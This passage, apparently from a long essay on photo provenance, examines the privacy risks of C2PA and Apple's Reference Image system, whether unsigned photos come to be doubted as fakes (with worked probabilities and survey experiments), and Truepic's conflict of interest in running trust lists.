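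Redaction changes only the editor's copy. The source may have sent the full version to a friend, or a server may have kept the old manifest to support durable credentials. If a server has it, a stranger could use the watermark in the published photo to find the location that the editor removed. The World Privacy Forum reports that C2PA's own harms assessment warns that redacted information "may still be accessible".

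Companies hold records too. Truepic's early system sent each photo to the company's server, which McGregor told Digital Trends created "an immutable copy of that data". A security guide for Arabic speakers told Truepic users to delete the app before a checkpoint, since they could log in later and get their images back. This worked only because the images were also stored off the phone. Truepic's *Privacy policy* now lists names, phone numbers, photos, locations and device information among the data the company may process for its customers. WITNESS warned that courts could demand such records from any company that kept them. It added that social media companies keep much of the metadata they strip from public view, and that courts have asked for it.

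### Apple's Reference Image

Apple designed its competing system partly around these risks. Apple (2026) argued that C2PA-based approaches can endanger photographers by tying a picture to a particular device or person. This criticism is fair for a camera that reuses one certificate, but less so for the Pixel 10, which does not.

In the optional Reference mode, the iPhone's sensor signs the raw pixels, and the phone stores them as a "digital negative" with two timestamps from Apple, one from before the shot and one from after. If the photographer chooses to "develop" the negative, the phone sends it to Apple's Private Cloud Compute, servers that Apple says even its own staff cannot look into. The servers check the sensor's signature, turn the raw data into a viewable picture and sign it. Gregory explains that every Reference Image carries the same Apple signature and that the system does not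 need a location. He praised Apple for separating trust in a picture from the photographer's identity. Gregory co-wrote WITNESS's 2019 report and worked on C2PA's harms assessment, and Apple briefed him before the launch.

Apple claims that an outsider cannot tell whether two Reference Images came from the same phone. Schneier (2026), in *Apple's Verified Photography System*, wrote that the system can verify this, but one of his readers pointed out that the Apple document he was describing says the opposite. Apple does keep a private record of which sensor took which photo, because it may need to revoke pictures from a compromised phone. It says the record contains no image data and is closed to the public. A court could still ask for it. InfoQ also reported objections from developers that the promise of anonymity depends on Apple's cloud.

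Sharing the undeveloped negative is riskier. Another of Schneier's readers quoted an Apple support page which warns that sharing a photo before development may reveal the phone's serial number and the full frame, including anything the photographer zoomed in to leave out. A frightened person in a hurry could easily share a photo too early, which is the sort of mistake WITNESS worried about in 2019.

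Apple also offers no way to black out part of a photo and keep its proof. If the student erases a neighbour's face, Gregory notes, the face remains in the Reference Image. She can share the edited picture without Apple's proof, or the proof with her neighbour's face in it. Under C2PA, a newspaper could cover the face and vouch for the edit under its own name, which gives readers weaker evidence but keeps the face hidden. Najem would also have gained little from Apple's system, because Apple describes it only for still photographs, and a picture without a location would not have helped him answer people who said he was lying about where he was.

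## Whether unsigned photos come to be treated as fake, and who profits

Muhammad Najem's phone ran Truepic's app and he was willing to show where he was, so he could answer the people who called him a liar. Someone who lacks such a phone, or has good reason to hide their location, has only an unsigned photo. That does little harm while few people sign. Once most photographers sign, viewers may start to treat a missing credential as a sign of fakery, and many of the people they wrongly disbelieve will be those who couldn't sign or didn't dare to.

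Sam Gregory of WITNESS made this argument in 2019, in Axios' *A digital breadcrumb trail for deepfakes*. He expected the "de facto excluded" to be people in the Global South and people with jailbroken phones (modified to remove the maker's software restrictions). He thought they would probably be women and probably live in rural areas. The article covered Truepic and two other start-ups, and Gregory was criticising the whole approach. He worried about what would happen "if they actually achieve their end-state goal".

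C2PA accepts much of this. Its *Initial Adoption Assessment* gives five ratings to the harm facing people with old devices or restricted internet access, and all five are "High".

### How much a missing credential should count

Invented numbers show why the objection depends on the success of signing. If 100 of 1,000 images are fake and no forger ever gets a capture credential onto a fake, the chance that an image without a credential is fake is 100 divided by the number of images without one.

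| Real photos signed | Credentials that survive | Real photos without a credential | Fakes | Chance that an image without a credential is fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | All | 855 | 100 | 10.5% |
| 90% | All | 90 | 100 | 53% |
| 90% | One in five | 738 | 100 | 12% |

A missing credential means almost nothing at 5% adoption, roughly the early-adopter stage, but at 90% viewers have good reason to doubt an unsigned image. The last row adds the stripping of credentials, which brings the figure most of the way back down. So the platforms' failure to keep credentials, McGregor's main complaint in 2023, currently protects people who don't sign their photos. That protection will shrink if California's rules work.

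*The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) replies that provenance can raise confidence in verified content even if it cannot label everything else. That is nearly right when few images are signed. But if 10% of all images are fake, the signed and unsigned groups together must average 10%, so if signed images are less likely than average to be fake, unsigned ones are more likely to be. In the first row, the unsigned group's risk rises by half a percentage point, and in the second by 43 points. The paper proposes prioritizing signing where authenticity matters most, such as election information and high-reach news. This would keep the overall share of signed images low, but a freelancer selling unsigned news photos would still compete in a field where nearly everyone else signs.

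The 53% is also an average over all photographers. Suppose that in one rural district only 5% of real photos carry credentials and 10% of images are fake. An unsigned picture from there has a 10.5% chance of being fake. A viewer who doesn't know where the picture came from will apply the 53%, which is correct for unsigned images overall but far too high for this district. An official photographed there taking a bribe could say, truthfully, that most unsigned images are fake. This would be a new source of the liar's dividend, the advantage a liar gains when real evidence can be dismissed as fake.

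### What viewers did in experiments

It is unclear whether people actually reason this way. No published experiment seems to have shown people signed camera photos next to unsigned ones and measured the effect on their belief in the unsigned ones.

Early research examined broken credentials. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) showed 595 American and British adults a mock Twitter feed with nine images and videos. Participants rated each item on a five-point scale before and after credentials were added. In feeds that mixed working and broken credentials, trust in honest items rose by 0.19 points if the credential worked. It fell by 0.53 if the credential was incomplete, as happens when someone edits a file in software that doesn't support the standard, and by 1.14 if the credential was marked invalid.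 Every item in the second round had a credential, so the experiment did not measure reactions to unsigned images.

It does suggest that an honest photographer can be worse off with a broken credential than if no pictures had credentials. Signed photos can fail validation just because they are old, as happened with the Arizona pilot image that Golaszewski and colleagues found. With McGregor's vanishing icon, she would at least avoid the red warning.

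Two of the five members of Feng's team worked at Adobe, which helped found C2PA, so they had no obvious motive to make credentials look bad.

*C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, by Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, reports more encouraging results from a much larger sample. In late 2024 the team showed previews of news articles to 6,114 adults in Norway, Britain and the United States. A full panel of credentials under the picture raised the perceived credibility of a news source's images by 0.77 points on a seven-point scale, and trust in the source by 0.50. A logo alone raised image credibility by only 0.09. The paper does not show whether unlabelled pictures lost credibility, because they served as the baseline. But the team has shared its data, and each participant was meant to see two different label conditions, so other researchers could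 check whether people rated unlabelled pictures lower after seeing labelled ones.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, measured belief in unmarked images directly, but alongside images that carried warnings. In April 2025 they showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, half of them AI-made, and asked whether the event in each had really happened. Two groups saw labels on three of the six AI images. The labels lowered belief in those images by about 0.27 standard deviations, while belief in the unlabelled images rose by 0.057, a small effect of about two points on a scale of 0 to 100. This is the opposite of what Gregory fears, because a missing warning suggests that a picture is real. A capture credential marks the real pictures instead, so the same reasoning should make viewers trust unmarked pictures less.

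A large online survey, *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), found the same habit. Participants judged news posts by whether the image had an AI label, and the labels did not make them look harder at the claim. They became more likely to believe misleading posts with unlabelled, human-made pictures. According to a summary of the study by CISPA, a German research centre, people also doubted true content with an AI label.

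The result closest to the objection comes from a 2020 experiment on headlines by Pennycook's team, described by Pawelczyk and colleagues. When the team put fact-checkers' warnings on some headlines, readers came to believe the unmarked ones more. When the team also marked some headlines as verified, the unmarked ones lost that advantage. Marking some items as verified can therefore lower belief in unmarked ones. But losing an undeserved advantage is much less than being seen as fake, and people may treat photos differently from headlines.

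Photographers would suffer if viewers took their work for fake. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency's photo or a matching AI image. Many thought the real photo was synthetic. Those who believed an image was AI-made were about 10 percentage points less favourable to the outlet, both in their demand for its newsletter and in their view of its quality, even when the photo was authentic. The study randomised the pictures and labels but not the beliefs, so part of that gap may come from people who already disliked the outlet and were readier to call its photos fake. But the result also supports McGregor, since honest photographers evidently face this suspicion even where credentials play no part.

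### Ibrahim's reply, and what McGregor meant by "generated"

Truepic replies that a credential is a sign that more information about a picture is available, not a verdict on the picture. Ibrahim described credentials this way in the Senate testimony where he warned against blind trust, and he named education as the most immediate way for government to help. *Tomorrow's great digital divide* (2025), from Gregory's organisation WITNESS, similarly argues that nobody should automatically discredit content that lacks provenance.

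The advice is good, but education may not be enough. Participants in Feng and colleagues' experiment rated their own understanding of the credentials at 4.11 out of 5, yet some of them read a warning about the record as a warning about the picture. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that warnings on some items make unlabelled ones more credible, even after researchers explain the labelling policy. Ibrahim's reply is also aimed at people who trust signed photos too much. At 90% adoption, a viewer could understand credentials perfectly and still be right to doubt an unsigned image.

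The company can also point out that signing is optional, and C2PA calls its standard "opt-in". But a photographer who refuses to sign can't control what viewers infer from her unsigned photos once everyone else signs theirs.

McGregor's own position is less clear. He told Hendrix that "every piece of content generated on the internet should be signed", which sounds like a call for the 90% world or beyond. But he was there to launch a labelled deepfake, and he had just been talking about AI companies that mark their output, so by "generated" he may have meant AI-generated. The two readings have opposite consequences for people with ordinary cameras. If half of the 100 fakes in the example were labelled as AI-made, and nobody signed camera photos, an unlabelled image would be fake with probability 5.3%, and these people would be better off than before. Earlier in the interview, McGregor said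 that Truepic used a new certificate "every time a photo or video is generated", which sounds like a description of all its signing. This makes the broader reading seem more likely, though a single word in a spoken interview can't settle the question.

### Signed photos that mislead

Viewers can also make the reverse error and trust a signed photo too much, because an authentic photo may not show what people say it shows. The *Newsroom Guide for Authentication and Verification in the AI Age* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, distinguishes between authentication, which establishes where an item came from, and verification, which establishes whether it shows what people say it does.

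Feng and colleagues give the example of a real photo of a meteor that seemed to be heading into a volcano. Someone reposted it with a caption saying the meteor had fallen in, although it probably came down about 10 kilometres away. A camera could have signed that photo, and it would pass every check. Going by Feng and colleagues' figures, credentials may make such pictures more convincing. For unedited pictures on lifestyle topics, participants agreed with the accompanying claims 0.21 points more after seeing credentials, but on average came no closer to the truth. Some of the extra agreement must therefore have gone to false claims.

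It was a worse failure when the Nikon camera signed an AI image in 2025, because in that case the record itself was false. Such cases can do damage even if they are rare. If one fake in a hundred got a capture credential in the 90% example, only one signed image in 811 would be fake, but forgers would presumably reserve the method for important pictures.

### The charge of self-interest

Truepic sells signatures, so it stands to gain if unsigned images lose their value. When McGregor warned that fakes would discredit real photos, he was describing a public harm that would also expand Truepic's market. Ibrahim was at least open about the connection. In his 2023 statement to senators, he described signing at the point of creation as the "optimal deployment" of the standard and, in the same sentence, as Truepic's speciality.

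The sharpest critic of the business side is Neal Krawetz, an image forensics specialist who runs the site Hacker Factor and worked on the Golaszewski study. He objects more to control than to price. In *C2PA and Untrusted Certificates*, he made his own root certificate, which sits at the top of a chain and vouches for the certificates below it. He then used it to issue signing certificates in other companies' names. "This is the same approach used by Truepic," he wrote, because "they created their own 'Truepic RootCA' certificate".

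The comparison is only partly fair. Every root certificate is self-made, including those behind secure websites, and Krawetz does not show that Truepic impersonated anyone. The important question is who vets an authority before verification software accepts it. Browser makers use a shared public database for this, and Krawetz objected that C2PA and the Adobe-led Content Authenticity Initiative had ignored it: "they want us to trust them for their own out-of-band trust list."

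A trust list is necessary because home-made signatures also pass verification. According to *The C2PA Trust Layer in 2026*, on SoftwareSeni's business blog, Krawetz forged a credential with the camera maker Leica's correct address, and only a site that checked the trust list flagged it. Whoever controls the list decides whose photos look trustworthy, and the early arrangements were informal. In April 2025, the developer Jonas Wagner found a list of known certificates and an email address for anyone who wanted to join it (Wagner, 2025).

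The best answer to this part of the charge is C2PA's conformance programme, under which applicants now have to meet published requirements. IPTC (2025) reported its launch in June 2025. But Truepic sits on the steering committee, so it still helps to govern a system in which it has products to sell. C2PA also acknowledges that open-source tools may struggle to get onto the trust list and that costs may exclude marginalised people. In *C2PA For Social Media* (2025), Tim Bray argued that a planned list of verified news publishers would be useless to a decentralised network whose tens of thousands of servers belong to co-operatives, university departments and groups of friends. He proposed that the servers sign with the certificates they already use for secure web connections.

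McGregor's "fractions and fractions of a penny" is the cost per file for customers of a large service. The $289 that Krawetz gave, according to SoftwareSeni, is the cost of one trusted signing certificate, which can sign any number of files, so both figures can be right. Spread over 100,000 photos, $289 comes to about 0.3 cents each. For someone who publishes ten photos a year, it is nearly $29 each, although most people would sign through an app or a phone and never buy a certificate.

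Truepic also does not collect a fee on every signature, because the standard is open and Truepic has competitors. DigiCert (2025), a large certificate company, announced that it was among the first authorities on C2PA's list, and Truepic now appears to buy certificates from SSL.com. Open-source tools exist too. ProofMode's *Empowering Mobile Journalism with CuttingRoom and C2PA* (2025) describes adding its signing software to an iPhone app for reporters.

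Truepic still has a conflict of interest, but that doesn't make its claims false. Krawetz, in *Authenticity from the attacker's perspective*, a set of slides from 2024, wrote that the hundreds of companies "that claim C2PA works are wrong". McGregor had made that claim to Hendrix, and anyone can test it by uploading files and running checkers. The platform tests suggest that McGregor overstated how well C2PA works, though Krawetz was too sweeping in rejecting it. McGregor's early statement to Kaptur that verified images could solve "the majority of trust issues online" looks like salesmanship compared with the half-point gain in source trust that Trattner and colleagues measured.

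Self-interest matters more where outsiders cannot check a company's work, as with Truepic's private fraud tests. McGregor told Kaptur that the tests were too sensitive to disclose. That is reasonable, since publishing the details would help people cheat. But an independent laboratory could measure how often the tests catch a photo of a screen, and how often they reject a genuine photo, without revealing how they work. Publishing those error rates would be a better reply to the charge of self-interest than pointing to the openness of the standard.
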